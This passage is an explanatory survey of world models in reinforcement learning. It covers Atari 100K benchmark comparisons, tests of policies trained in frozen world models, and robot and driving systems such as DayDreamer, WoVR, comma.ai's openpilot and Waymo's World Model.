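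A policy trained with the penalty can still move away from its data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO reached 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. The recordings were varied enough for the model to predict useful movements that no recorded policy had aimed for. Yu and colleagues suspect that data from the partly trained policies gave worse results because the actions varied too little. The best λ can therefore differ from one set of recordings to another, and finding it usually takes the real trials that offline training is meant to avoid.

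## What benchmark scores show about the agent and about its model

Researchers usually judge whether training in imagined rollouts has worked by the policy's score in the real environment. But that score measures the whole agent, including the learning algorithm and the fresh real data that kept correcting the world model. An agent can score well even if its world model is of little use by itself, and recent tests suggest that this is common.

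### Atari 100K

The Atari 100K benchmark gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. The program repeats each action for four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play. The benchmark doesn't limit computation, so an agent can train on any number of imagined steps.

The games score on very different scales, so papers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

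(agent − random) / (human − random)

In *Pong*, random play scores −20.7 and the human reference is 14.6, so an agent that scores 20 has a human-normalized score of 40.7/35.3 ≈ 1.15. JEDI's score of 155.6 in *Breakout*, where the human reference is only 30.5, normalizes to 5.3. Its score of 95 in *Private Eye*, where the human reference is 69,571, normalizes to 0.001.

A few games can dominate the average. JEDI averages 1.450 but beats the human reference in only 11 games, and *Boxing*, *Krull* and *Breakout* make up just over half of its total. Many papers also give the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

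The figures below come from Lim and colleagues, *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026). The Simulus average is calculated from its published scores in the 26 games.

| Agent | How it learns | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Model-free, also predicts embeddings | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| MR.Q | Model-free, also predicts embeddings | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| NASDAQ | Model-free, also predicts the next frame | 0.93 | 0.42 |
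| IRIS | Imagined rollouts | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| DreamerV3 | Imagined rollouts | 1.13 or 1.25 | 0.50 or 0.54 |
| STORM | Imagined rollouts | 1.14 or 1.27 | 0.56 |
| JEDI | Imagined rollouts | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| DIAMOND | Imagined rollouts | 1.46 | 0.64 |
| TWISTER | Imagined rollouts | 1.62 | – |
| Simulus | Imagined rollouts | 1.65 | – |
| BBF | Model-free | 2.25 | – |
| EfficientZero V2 | Searches ahead with a learned model | 2.43 | – |

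The two highest averages come from an agent that plans and one that never generates experience from a model. Kim and colleagues report that, among token-based world models, their copying method beats Simulus across the 26 games.

Small differences between these averages mean little. DreamerV3 has two values here, and Mete and colleagues report a third, 0.97, in their test of optimistic world models. JEDI's average uses the better score from two batch sizes for each game, and would be 1.36 if either batch size were used for every game. Hafner and colleagues note that the original EfficientZero resets levels early to make its data more varied, which makes its scores hard to compare with others.

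One game's score can also move an agent several places in a ranking. TWISTER's published score of 22,234 in *Gopher* adds 0.39 to its average human-normalized score. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 1,817 from a rerun. Using that score would lower TWISTER's published average from 1.62 to about 1.26. The rerun was a single training run, so the published score may still be typical.

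Training times differ much more than the scores do. On one RTX 3090, training on a single game took a little over 4 hours for DreamerV3, about 5 for STORM, about 10 for TWISTER, about 24 for Simulus and nearly 150 for DIAMOND.

### DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks

Atari 100K covers one kind of task, and designers can tune an agent to it. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 in eight domains with the same settings, using one A100 GPU per agent.

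| Domain | Tasks | Real experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million frames | Beat MuZero with a fraction of its computing |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 50 million frames | Matched PPG, a tuned specialist |
| DMLab (3D spaces) | 30 | 100 million frames | Beat IMPALA and R2D2+, which had 1 billion steps |
| Atari 100K | 26 | 400,000 frames | Beat IRIS and SPR, but not EfficientZero |
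| Control from body measurements | 18 | 500,000 steps | Beat D4PG, DMPO and MPO |
| Control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Beat DrQ-v2 and CURL |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tests) | 23 | Varies | Beat Boot DQN |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million steps | Found a diamond in every run |

DreamerV3 also beat PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in every domain. PPO likewise had fixed settings, chosen to do well across the domains. The results are strong evidence that one agent design can learn many kinds of task without adjustment.

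DreamerV3 has scored poorly on simulated bodies that are harder to control. In *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, Acharjee and Ravindran (2026) ran it on 28 control tasks with body measurements as input. After 500,000 steps, it scored 4 out of 1,000 at making a dog run and 1 at making a humanoid walk. Their model-free agent, ULD, scored 569 and 883 on the same two tasks.

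### Model-free agents that learn to predict

ULD, MR.Q and NASDAQ train their networks to make the kinds of predictions a world model makes, but they don't train the agent in imagined rollouts. NASDAQ learns values from real experience, using a network that also has to predict the next frame and the rewards of the next few steps. These predictions only shape the network's features. MR.Q and ULD predict embeddings of later observations rather than the next frame, together with rewards and the end of the episode.

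NASDAQ's score on Atari 100K depends heavily on two extra predictions, the next frame and short-term rewards. It averages 0.38 without either, 0.86 when it predicts the next frame, and 0.93 when it also predicts short-term rewards. NASDAQ still scores below DreamerV3, but that version of DreamerV3 has about 200 million parameters, 40 times as many as NASDAQ.

The order reverses on simulated control:

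| Average score out of 1,000, 28 tasks | From body measurements | From images |
|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 805 | 606 |
| MR.Q | 791 | 598 |
| DreamerV3 | 530 | 463 |

NASDAQ has an advantage here, because its designers set the weights of its extra losses separately for each benchmark.

ULD's Atari results don't belong in the Atari 100K table, because ULD trained on 10 million frames, 25 times as many as Atari 100K allows. With that much experience, DreamerV3 averaged 3.74 and ULD averaged 2.54 in the ULD paper's own results, although one sentence in the paper lists DreamerV3 among the agents that ULD beats on Atari.

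Acharjee and Ravindran suggest that the advantage of model-based agents may come from the features they learn rather than the experience they generate. The control scores fit this view but the Atari scores don't, and neither set is conclusive because the agents also differ in size and learning algorithm. MBPO is clearer evidence that imagined experience itself helps on simulated bodies, because extra updates without imagined experience recovered only a little of the gain.

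### Training new policies in frozen models

Lu and colleagues tested the world models separately from the agents that had produced them. They first reproduced five agents on *Pong*, with scores comparable to the published ones. Then they froze each final world model and trained a new policy from random weights entirely inside it, using that agent's own learning procedure. Finally, they played 20 real games with each policy.

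In *Pong*, a player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins, so returns range from −21 to 21. Lu and colleagues also ran four of the agents on all of Atari 100K. The Atari averages below are human-normalised and are calculated from the scores they list for each game.

| Agent | *Pong*, original policy | *Pong*, new policy | Atari average, original | Atari average, new | Games where the new policy did worse |
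|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | – | – | – |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 1.41 | 0.53 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 1.73 | 1.29 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 1.03 | −0.14 | 26 of 26 |

They left DIAMOND out of the wider test because training one new policy in its model took 260 to 280 hours.

Scores in *Pong* drop severely for four of the agents, and DreamerV3's was already too low to fall much further. The models differ more across Atari as a whole. Policies trained in STORM's frozen models scored exactly zero in 13 games, including *Crazy Climber*, where random play earns about 10,800. Simulus's new policies did far better. They still averaged above the human reference, kept most of the original score in *Breakout* (138 against 162) and improved on it in *Krull*, *Demon Attack* and *Hero*, but in *Kangaroo*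 the score fell from 8,220 to 0. It is therefore fair to call STORM's models "weak", but whether Simulus's models are weak depends on the game.

These results rest on one training run per agent. A poor score can also be partly due to the learning procedure. When Lu and colleagues trained a standard policy on the images from DIAMOND's frozen *Pong* model, it scored −19.7 instead of −9.6, while the same change raised TWISTER's score from −13.3 to −8.4.

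### Disappearing balls and extra weight on the ball

To find errors in the models, Lu and colleagues ran a separate policy, trained in the real *Pong*, inside each one for up to 512 steps. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. The ball interacted wrongly with the paddle in TWISTER's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The paddle failed to respond to actions in STORM's. These are examples, and the same kind of failure could occur in several models.

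The agents' own policies had produced consistent-looking rollouts in the same models. A designer who watched only those would probably have missed the problem.

Most of the failures involved the ball, which covers very few pixels. Lu and colleagues therefore added a loss term for the ball alone, a method they call concept-guided spatial regularisation:

L = L_image + λ · Σ m_p (x_p − x̂_p)² / max(1, Σ m_p) + L_other

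Here *x_p* and *x̂_p* are the real and predicted values of pixel *p*, and the mask *m_p* is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. SAM2, an automatic segmentation model, supplies the masks. A small object counts as much as a large one because the sum is divided by the size of the ball. If a two-pixel ball vanishes, the ordinary loss rises by about 0.0005, as it did for the two-pixel fireball, while the new term rises by 1. Even when weighted by λ = 0.01, the new term adds about 20 times as much to the total loss as the ordinary loss does.

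For this test, Lu and colleagues trained each model in three runs on the same 100,000 recorded steps, then trained the same type of policy on the generated images.

| World model | *Pong* return, ordinary loss | *Pong* return, extra weight on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

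The method helped four of the five, but every policy still lost on average. STORM's main fault was how it responded to actions, and rendering the ball more sharply can't fix that.

The table probably overstates the gains, because Lu and colleagues tried three values of λ for each model and reported the best real *Pong* return. DreamerV3, for example, scored −13.4 with λ = 0.1 and −21.0 with either of the other values. On a second set of recordings, at least one value of λ again helped each of the same four models, but the best value was usually different. The method also requires someone to know which object matters, and it has no obvious way to emphasise a rule of the game that isn't visible in any particular place. Lu and colleagues tested it only in *Pong*, on models of about 10 to 220 million parameters.

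### Is the model only a local source of extra data?

Lu and colleagues suggest that these agents may not need a model that works everywhere. During normal training, the model generates extra experience close to what the current policy encounters, and new real data keeps correcting the model as the policy changes. The model can therefore help the policy improve even if it never becomes a reliable simulator.

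If so, freezing the model partway through training should hurt performance. They tested this by extending training to 1.5 times the normal budget and freezing the model at different points, while the policy kept learning and collecting real data.

| *Pong* return at the end, by when the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
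| At 50% of the normal budget | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3's results fit the explanation well. DIAMOND and TWISTER also got worse with frozen models, but the earliest freeze did the least damage, although under this explanation it should have done the most. Simulus did better with a frozen model. Lu and colleagues conclude that constant refitting explains only part of the gap.

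The last row also suggests that a model may be accurate enough around good play to maintain a skilled policy, yet still be poor for training a policy that starts from random weights. With STORM's model frozen at the normal end of training, an already skilled policy finished at 20.0, while a policy trained from random weights in STORM's final model got −21.0. For Simulus the figures are 18.9 and −11.6. The comparison is loose, because the skilled policies also kept receiving new real situations to start rollouts from.

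### Why Dreamer 4 is not a counterexample

Dreamer 4 improved its Minecraft policy inside a frozen model, which is consistent with these results. The policy had already learned to imitate recorded players, and a penalty kept it close to their behaviour during this training, so it stayed mostly in situations covered by the model's training data.

The models were also trained very differently. Dreamer 4's model has 1.6 billion parameters and learned from 2,541 hours of play by many people, over a thousand times the amount of play allowed in Atari 100K. Each Atari model learned from two hours of play by a single agent, much of it recorded while the agent was still playing badly. Nobody has separated the effects of the data, the model's size and the starting policy. Training a Minecraft policy from random weights in Dreamer 4's frozen model would be closer to the *Pong* test.

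The Atari results also don't rule out training an agent from scratch in a frozen world model. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to dodge fireballs this way, though the game was simple and random play covered it well.

### Why prediction error is a poor guide

Designers train a world model to reduce its average prediction error on recorded data, but they want to use it to train a policy that earns a high return in the real environment. Researchers call this gap objective mismatch.

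A model of *Pong* that leaves out only the ball can have a lower error than a far more useful model. If a second model draws the ball correctly but makes every pixel 0.05 too bright, its mean squared error is 0.0025, five times that of the model without the ball. Yet a policy can learn to hit the ball only from the second model.

The problem also occurs when agents predict body measurements instead of images. Liu and colleagues studied OFENet, an earlier model-free agent that predicts its next body measurements. On the dog-running task, a few measurements with large ranges accounted for most of the prediction loss, so training did little to make the network represent the others. OFENet scored 66 on this task, compared with 300 for MR.Q. Rescaling every measurement to a similar range raised OFENet's average over the 28 control tasks from 567 to 587.

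Even a loss that weights everything correctly would measure error only on the recordings, while a new policy may reach situations they don't cover and exploit the model's mistakes there. Watching the rollouts is not a reliable way to judge the model either. Giving the ball extra weight in the loss improved the policies trained in Simulus's model by nearly 12 points, but Lu and colleagues could see no clear improvement in the model's rollouts. In the HaWMPO robot experiments, picture quality was worse than chance at identifying false predictions.

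### Three more useful tests

The most direct test of whether a model can replace the real environment for practice is to freeze the model and train a policy from scratch in it, as Lu and colleagues did. The policy has many chances to exploit the model's errors, and its score in the real environment shows how much this hurts performance. But the test takes a lot of compute, and a bad score doesn't show what went wrong. Some uses, such as improving a policy that already works, don't need a model that can pass it.

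It is easier to test whether the model ranks finished policies in the same order as the real environment does. WorldGym does this for robot policies by running each one in video generated by a world model and having a vision-language model judge whether the task succeeded. Suppose three policies succeed in 10%, 30% and 50% of real attempts, and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The predicted rates are far too high but the ranking is correct, so the model is useful for choosing between the policies but misleading as a guide to whether any of them is ready to use. A good ranking also doesn't show that the model is safe to train in, because the finished policies had no chance to adapt to its errors.

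The third option is to check rollouts against known laws. In *Pong*, a program could count the balls, check that the ball changes direction only when it hits something, and compare the paddle's movement with the chosen action. These checks need no matching recording, so they work even when chance makes a rollout differ from the real game. They also show which part of the model to repair. But they cover only the laws someone thought to include, and a check on the ball alone would miss a paddle that doesn't respond to the player's actions.

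## Transfer to physical robots and road vehicles

Physical robots and cars are harder to learn on than the real *Pong*, a program that waits for each action and can restart at any time. Whether a gripper holds a banana can depend on friction or on a gap of a millimetre, and a camera may show neither. If 0.2 seconds pass between the camera image and the movement of the wheels, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers six metres, so a policy trained without this delay will steer too late. Cameras get knocked and sunlight moves across the scene, changing the image but not the task. After a failed attempt, someone usually has to put the objects back.

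### DayDreamer: four robots learning in real time

One way to deal with these problems is to train the agent on the robot itself and use imagined rollouts to reduce the number of real attempts. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) did this in *DayDreamer* with an agent based on DreamerV2. They trained four robots with the same settings, without a simulator or demonstrations.

| Robot and task | Actions per second | Real time | Result | Model-free comparison |
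|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, four legs: roll over, stand up and walk | 20 | 1 hour | Walks at the target speed | Rolls over but never stands |
| UR5 arm: move balls between two bins | 2 | 8 hours | 2.5 balls per minute, close to a person with a joystick | Picks balls up and drops them in the same bin |
| XArm: move a soft object between two bins | About 0.5 | 10 hours | 3.1 pick-ups per minute, similar to a person | Same failure as on the UR5 |
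| Sphero Ollie, wheeled: drive to a fixed point | 2 | 2 hours | Reaches the point and stays near it | About as good |

At these rates, the A1 took about 72,000 actions in its hour and the other robots took fewer, so all four learned from fewer actions than the 100,000 that Atari 100K allows for one game.

The A1 started on its back, rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking by the end of the hour. Wu and colleagues then pushed it with a pole, and after ten more minutes of learning it could withstand light pushes or quickly get up again. The reward helped by breaking the task into parts. The robot earned points for being upright, then for the right hip, shoulder and knee positions, and finally for speed, and each part counted only once the earlier ones were mostly satisfied.

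The tasks needed few resets because the A1 learned to get up by itself after a fall and the arms carried objects back and forth between the bins. People moved the A1 only when it reached the edge of the training area. One process chose the robot's actions while another trained the networks, so the robot never had to wait for an update.

The XArm had trained after dark near large windows. At sunrise its performance collapsed because bright rays of light crossed the camera image. After about five hours of further learning it recovered and then did better than before, whereas a policy with fixed weights could not have adapted.

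The results on the arms are strong evidence that imagined practice can reduce training time on real robots when rewards are rare. The evidence from the wheeled robot is weaker, since a model-free agent did just as well. The A1's learning curve comes from a single training run. Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning wear out the hardware, which may then need repairs.

### WoVR: practising in generated video

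A robot that starts from random movements needs hours to learn even a simple task. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy can start from human demonstrations instead, but imitation alone often leaves it unreliable. WoVR (Jiang et al.) improves such a policy by training it in a video world model.

The model is based on Wan2.2, an openly available video generator with 5 billion parameters. The original generator takes a written prompt. Jiang and colleagues replaced the prompt with the robot's actions, each of which specifies a small movement and rotation of the gripper and whether it should open or close. They also used the actions to adjust the network's internal features for each frame. An imagined attempt proceeds as follows:

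1. The model receives the first real frame of the attempt and the four most recent frames.
2. The policy looks at the latest image and chooses a short block of actions.
3. The model generates the frames that should follow, in five denoising steps.
4. A small image classifier checks whether the task has succeeded. If it hasn't, the new frames become the recent frames and the process repeats.

The first frame keeps the scene stable because it never contains the model's own errors. In a test on simulated tasks, removing it raised the Fréchet video distance (lower is better) of 512-frame videos from 73 to 124.

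Some rollouts start shortly before the original policy usually starts to go wrong, such as just before the gripper closes. Jiang and colleagues choose one such moment for each task and give the model the first frame and the last four recorded frames before it.

The last part of the method refits the world model once. After a first phase of imagined training, the improved policy makes some real attempts, and the model trains on these as well. Policy training then resumes in the updated model. The Dreamer agents refit their models continuously, which would require someone to supervise a physical robot throughout training.

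### Simulated results with equal real data

The main comparison used LIBERO, a physics simulator for robot arms, as the real environment. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, and the starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task. Each method could then make 2,500 attempts per group in LIBERO. Online training used these attempts to improve the policy directly, with the same GRPO algorithm that WoVR uses on imagined attempts. WMPO, the earlier system from Zhu and colleagues, used them all to train its world model. WoVR used 1,500 attempts by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one.

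| Success rate | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% | 40.5% |
| Online training | 66.6% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 14.6% | 44.6% |
| WMPO | 67.8% | 65.4% | 56.6% | 13.8% | 50.9% |
| WoVR | 84.2% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 69.5% |

WMPO made no progress on the longest tasks, where an imagined attempt has the most time to go wrong. WoVR more than doubled the success rate on those tasks, though it still failed nearly two-thirds of the time. A starting policy that had learned from the full set of demonstrations had less room to improve. WoVR raised its average success rate from 88.1% to 96.0%, and WMPO raised it to 92.4%.

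The source of the extra data mattered more than the amount. On the Spatial and Object tasks, a model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the same policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Before the refit, success in the imagined rollouts kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, a sign of model exploitation. The gap narrowed afterwards.

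Both methods had the same number of real attempts but not the same amount of computing. WoVR could generate many more imagined attempts, while online training had only 2,500 to learn from. Jiang and colleagues later compared WoVR+, an extended version, with online training both with and without such a limit, on two tasks in another simulator, RoboTwin. From random starting positions, the policy succeeded 72% of the time before training, 74% after online training with the same number of real attempts as WoVR+, and 93% after training in the world model. Online training without the limit reached 97%. The world model therefore saves real attempts but doesn't produce a better policy than unlimited practice in the real environment.

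### Two physical arms and 30 trials per task

Jiang and colleagues then tested WoVR on a Franka Panda, a precise research arm, and an AgileX Piper, whose position readings are noisier. On each arm, one policy and one world model covered all three tasks. They tested every policy 30 times per task.

| Arm | Task | Before | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Put a banana on a plate | 36.7% | 56.7% | 86.7% |
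| Panda | Put bread in a toaster | 70.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Panda | Open a drawer | 46.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Panda | Average | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Piper | Put a cube in a box | 23.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Piper | Put a tomato in a box and close the lid | 13.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Piper | Fold a towel | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Piper | Average | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

The physical experiments left out the refit to save effort. The world model instead learned from attempts by several versions of the policy, saved at different points during the policy's training on demonstrations. This gave the model more varied actions to learn from, including clumsy ones. The results therefore show that training in a frozen world model can improve a physical robot's policy, at least when the policy already works some of the time.

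The world model needed a modest amount of data. On the Panda, it learned from 120 attempts per task, in addition to the policy's 25 demonstrations per task. Each attempt lasted at most 160 steps. The arm's data was recorded ten times per second. If the arm also acted at that rate, the 360 attempts across the three tasks contained at most 96 minutes of movement, excluding the time needed to reset the objects.

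Thirty trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. A policy that succeeds half the time on average will score between 33% and 67% in about 95 out of 100 such tests. The banana result is still convincing, because successes rose from 11 to 26 out of 30. The increases on the drawer task (14 to 19) and the towel task (3 to 6) could each easily be due to chance.

Combining the tasks gives more reliable results. Successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90 on the Panda, which is very unlikely to be luck, and from 14 to 26 on the Piper, which is borderline. WoVR's lead over WMPO is fairly well supported on the Panda but not on the Piper. However, repeating the training could produce a noticeably better or worse policy, and more trials of the same policy would not show how large that variation is.

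Jiang and colleagues tested several saved versions of the original policy on the robot and used the best one as the starting point, so the comparison, if anything, favors the original policy. They also repeated the Piper experiment with π0.5, a different and stronger VLA policy, and its average success rate rose from 34.4% to 56.7%. This result makes it more likely that the method helps on the Piper.

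The Piper's noise also affected how the arm carried out actions. The Panda adds each small movement to its measured position. This made the gripper drift on the Piper, so Jiang and colleagues instead added the total of all movements since the start of the attempt to the initial position. Later measurement errors then don't affect the target position, but the method also doesn't correct for a real bump that pushes the arm off course. The policy has to detect the bump from the camera image and correct for it.

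### A grasp that works only in the prediction

Jiang and colleagues show a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails on the physical robot. A video model can easily make this mistake because it learns how grasps usually look. In most recordings where the fingers close around a banana, the banana rises with them. If the fingers are slightly too high, the image may look almost the same, but the banana slips. The model needs recordings of such near misses to learn the difference, and even then a single camera may not show it.

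One false success can have a large effect on training, because GRPO gives a rare success more weight than a common one. If all eight attempts in a group would fail on the real robot but the model wrongly shows one succeeding, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training then makes every action in the false success more likely. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 1.

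False successes are therefore most harmful on hard tasks, where the policy most needs to improve. WoVR reduces them by shortening rollouts and refitting the model, and HaWMPO lowers the reward for clips that look unreliable, but neither method guarantees that a predicted grasp will hold on a real robot.

### WMPO, RISE and WoVR+ compared

These systems differ in how much of the robot's input they predict. WMPO and WoVR generate video from one camera. Many VLA policies also use wrist cameras and readings of the robot's joint positions, which help when a hand blocks the main camera's view.

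RISE, a 2026 system from Yang, Lin and colleagues, uses one model to predict video from several cameras and a separate value model to estimate how far the task has progressed. The progress estimates can distinguish a nearly finished attempt from one that failed immediately, whereas a success classifier labels both as failures.

Jiang and colleagues extended WoVR to three cameras in WoVR+. For each planned action, a program calculates where the gripper should go and draws it into each camera's view as a coloured circle. The circle's size shows the distance, its colour shows how far the gripper is open, and small axes show the gripper's orientation. This gives the video model a direct link between a motor command and a place in the image. The system also has to supply the policy with joint positions, for which it uses the commanded positions, on the assumption that the joints reach them.

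| System | What it predicts | How it judges success | Gain on physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | Video from one camera | A classifier scores short clips | 51.1% to 64.5% on the Panda, 15.5% to 18.9% on the Piper |
| WoVR | Video from one camera | A classifier scores single frames | 51.1% to 80.0% on the Panda, 15.5% to 28.9% on the Piper |
| RISE | Video from several cameras | A value model estimates progress | About 35 to 45 percentage points over earlier methods on three tasks |
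| WoVR+ | Video from three cameras, plus joint positions | Classifiers for each task or stage, using all three views | 39.2% to 55.8% across six tasks |

Only the WMPO and WoVR rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same robots, tasks and starting policy. The gains for RISE and WoVR+ also depend on how hard their tasks were and how good their starting policies were.

The six WoVR+ tasks ranged from pressing a button to folding a towel with two arms. A single policy learned all of them, starting from 100 demonstrations per task, and the world model learned from 120 further attempts per task. The overall rise from 47 to 67 successes out of 120 is probably real, but 20 trials per task are too few to compare the results for individual tasks.

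Before using the model for policy training, Jiang and colleagues tested whether it could be used to evaluate finished policies. They ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times on the robot and 120 times in the model, starting from the same images. The correlation between the real and predicted success rates was 0.97. Six pairs of rates are a small sample, but the correlation is better evidence than video quality alone.

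The way the policy explores also affects how well training works. A VLA policy often chooses a block of several actions at once, and WoVR+ gives each action as a set of target joint positions. If training adds separate random noise to each target, the commands jerk the arm back and forth, a motion that is rare in the recordings used to train the world model. Jiang and colleagues added the same random change to every target in a block, so the arm tries a different but smooth movement. In RoboTwin, this raised the final success rate with random starting positions from 74% to 92% on one task and from 86% to 94% on the other.

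### Packing a phone without long predictions

Jiang and colleagues also tested a longer task, in which a two-armed robot packs a phone. The robot has to position the base of a box, put the phone inside, turn the lid and pass it to the other hand, and close the box. The task takes about 700 control steps, or 70 seconds.

When the world model generated the whole task, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the policy would complete the later stages. Starting each stage from recorded frames avoided much of this error. Each version of the training used the same amount of real data and computing, and the robot always performed the complete task in the final test.

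| Imagined training | Complete tasks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Start at the beginning, reward only for finishing | 10 |
| Start at the beginning, reward for each stage | 11 |
| Start only near the last stage | 10 |
| Start at each stage as often as the policy normally reaches it | 4 |
| Start at each stage equally often | 15 |

The fifth version did well on the early stages but completed the last one in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached it. With equal practice at every stage, the robot completed the last stage in 15 of 16 trials. The policy therefore needed enough practice at closing the box as well as short rollouts.

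The gap between 15 complete tasks and the 10 or 11 of most other versions could still be due to chance. The method also needs people to divide the task into stages and supply recordings from the start of each stage. This is reasonable for packing a phone, but it would be harder for a household robot whose tasks have no fixed order.

### comma.ai: a driving policy trained in a learned simulator

Driving involves less physical contact than packing a phone, but mistakes are more dangerous. Comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that controls a car's steering and speed while a person supervises. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes how the company trains the driving policy in simulators built from recordings.

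Recordings of good driving show what people do in the middle of a lane but rarely how to recover from a position a metre to the left. A policy trained only to copy these recordings may make a small error, reach a situation it hasn't learned about and then make a larger error. It needs to practise recovering from its own mistakes, which is safer in a simulator.

The version that *openpilot 0.11* describes uses a world model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It generates the views from two cameras at five frames per second. Training works as follows:

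1. The world model receives two seconds of a recorded drive and one second from later in the same recording.
2. The policy receives only the past frames and chooses how to steer and accelerate.
3. The program adds disturbances, such as delayed or inaccurate steering, and the world model generates the next frame.
4. The world model also predicts which actions would take the car from its current position to where it was in the later clip.
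5. Training makes the policy's actions more like these predicted ones.

For example, if the simulated car has drifted to the left, the later clip shows where the human driver ended up, and the world model can use that clip to find a way back. The policy has to learn the same correction without access to that clip. The simulated part of each sequence lasts up to seven seconds.

This is imitation learning on imagined rollouts. The policy has no reward to maximise, so training pushes it less towards exploiting errors in the world model than GRPO does. But it will still learn the wrong action if the world model generates a wrong frame or a poor correction.

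### How a policy can cheat in a simulator

comma.ai's earlier simulator used geometry to shift recorded images to a new viewpoint, a method called reprojection. It could place the car accurately to the left or right of its recorded path, but it could simulate only small changes in speed. *openpilot 0.11* blames this for the earlier policies' trouble in settling on a reasonable motorway speed.

The reprojected images also contained artefacts, and the policy learned to use them as clues. For example, if shifting the camera to the left always stretches the edge of the image in the same way, the policy can learn to steer right whenever it detects the stretching, without learning to recognise the lane. This works in the simulator but fails on the road, where the camera doesn't produce the distortion. comma.ai could remove the artefacts with more hand-written rules or limit how much information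 the policy received, but both made improvement harder.

A policy can exploit flaws in a learned simulator even when it is much smaller than the simulator, because a small network can still learn a simple artefact. Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball controller was about 1,500 times smaller than the memory network that simulated the game, yet it found movements that made fireballs disappear. *openpilot 0.11* therefore goes too far in claiming that a policy won't exploit the simulator as long as it is the smaller of the two. The risk is probably lower for comma.ai's policy, which imitates suggested actions, than for Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which maximised a reward.

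comma.ai also checks whether the generated car follows its commands. In one test, the program tells the car to move one metre to the side, and a separate network estimates the movement from the generated video. Giving the action more influence during generation made the video follow the commands much more closely.

### What comma.ai put on the road

The learned simulator reached users in two steps. *openpilot 0.10* introduced a policy that learned from the world model's planned actions, but its training video still came from the reprojection simulator. In version 0.11, both the training video and the planned actions came from the world model. comma.ai released version 0.11 on 17 March 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot*, a write-up on a personal site.

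*openpilot 0.11* describes the driving policy as, to the company's knowledge, the first robotics agent shipped to users after training entirely in a learned simulation. A separate network, trained outside the simulation, detects lane lines and other cars. The system uses that network's output mainly for the display, but also as a fallback for detecting the car ahead.

comma.ai reports that the new policy chooses motorway speeds more reliably and reacts better to parked cars. Drivers who tried an early version also chose its learned speed control more often than the older cruise control. This shows that a policy trained in generated video can be useful in ordinary cars, but the number of people who choose a feature says little about safety. The release gives no crash rate or comparison of how often drivers had to take over.

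*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) describes a driving policy that was first trained by other means and then with reinforcement learning in a world model. It had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than the earlier policy, including scenes where parked vehicles blocked part of the road. These results come from simulation, so they don't show that the improvement carries over to a real car.

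### Waymo: testing a driver and training one

The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) built its World Model by adapting Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to driving. The model generates what a car's cameras and lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) would record. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, the adapted model can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

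Engineers can use the World Model to change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles or alter the road layout. They can also change the car's own actions. If a Waymo car gave way on a recorded drive, for example, they can simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Reprojection methods break down when the new route is too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured the views needed. The World Model can generate those views. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into simulated camera and lidar data.

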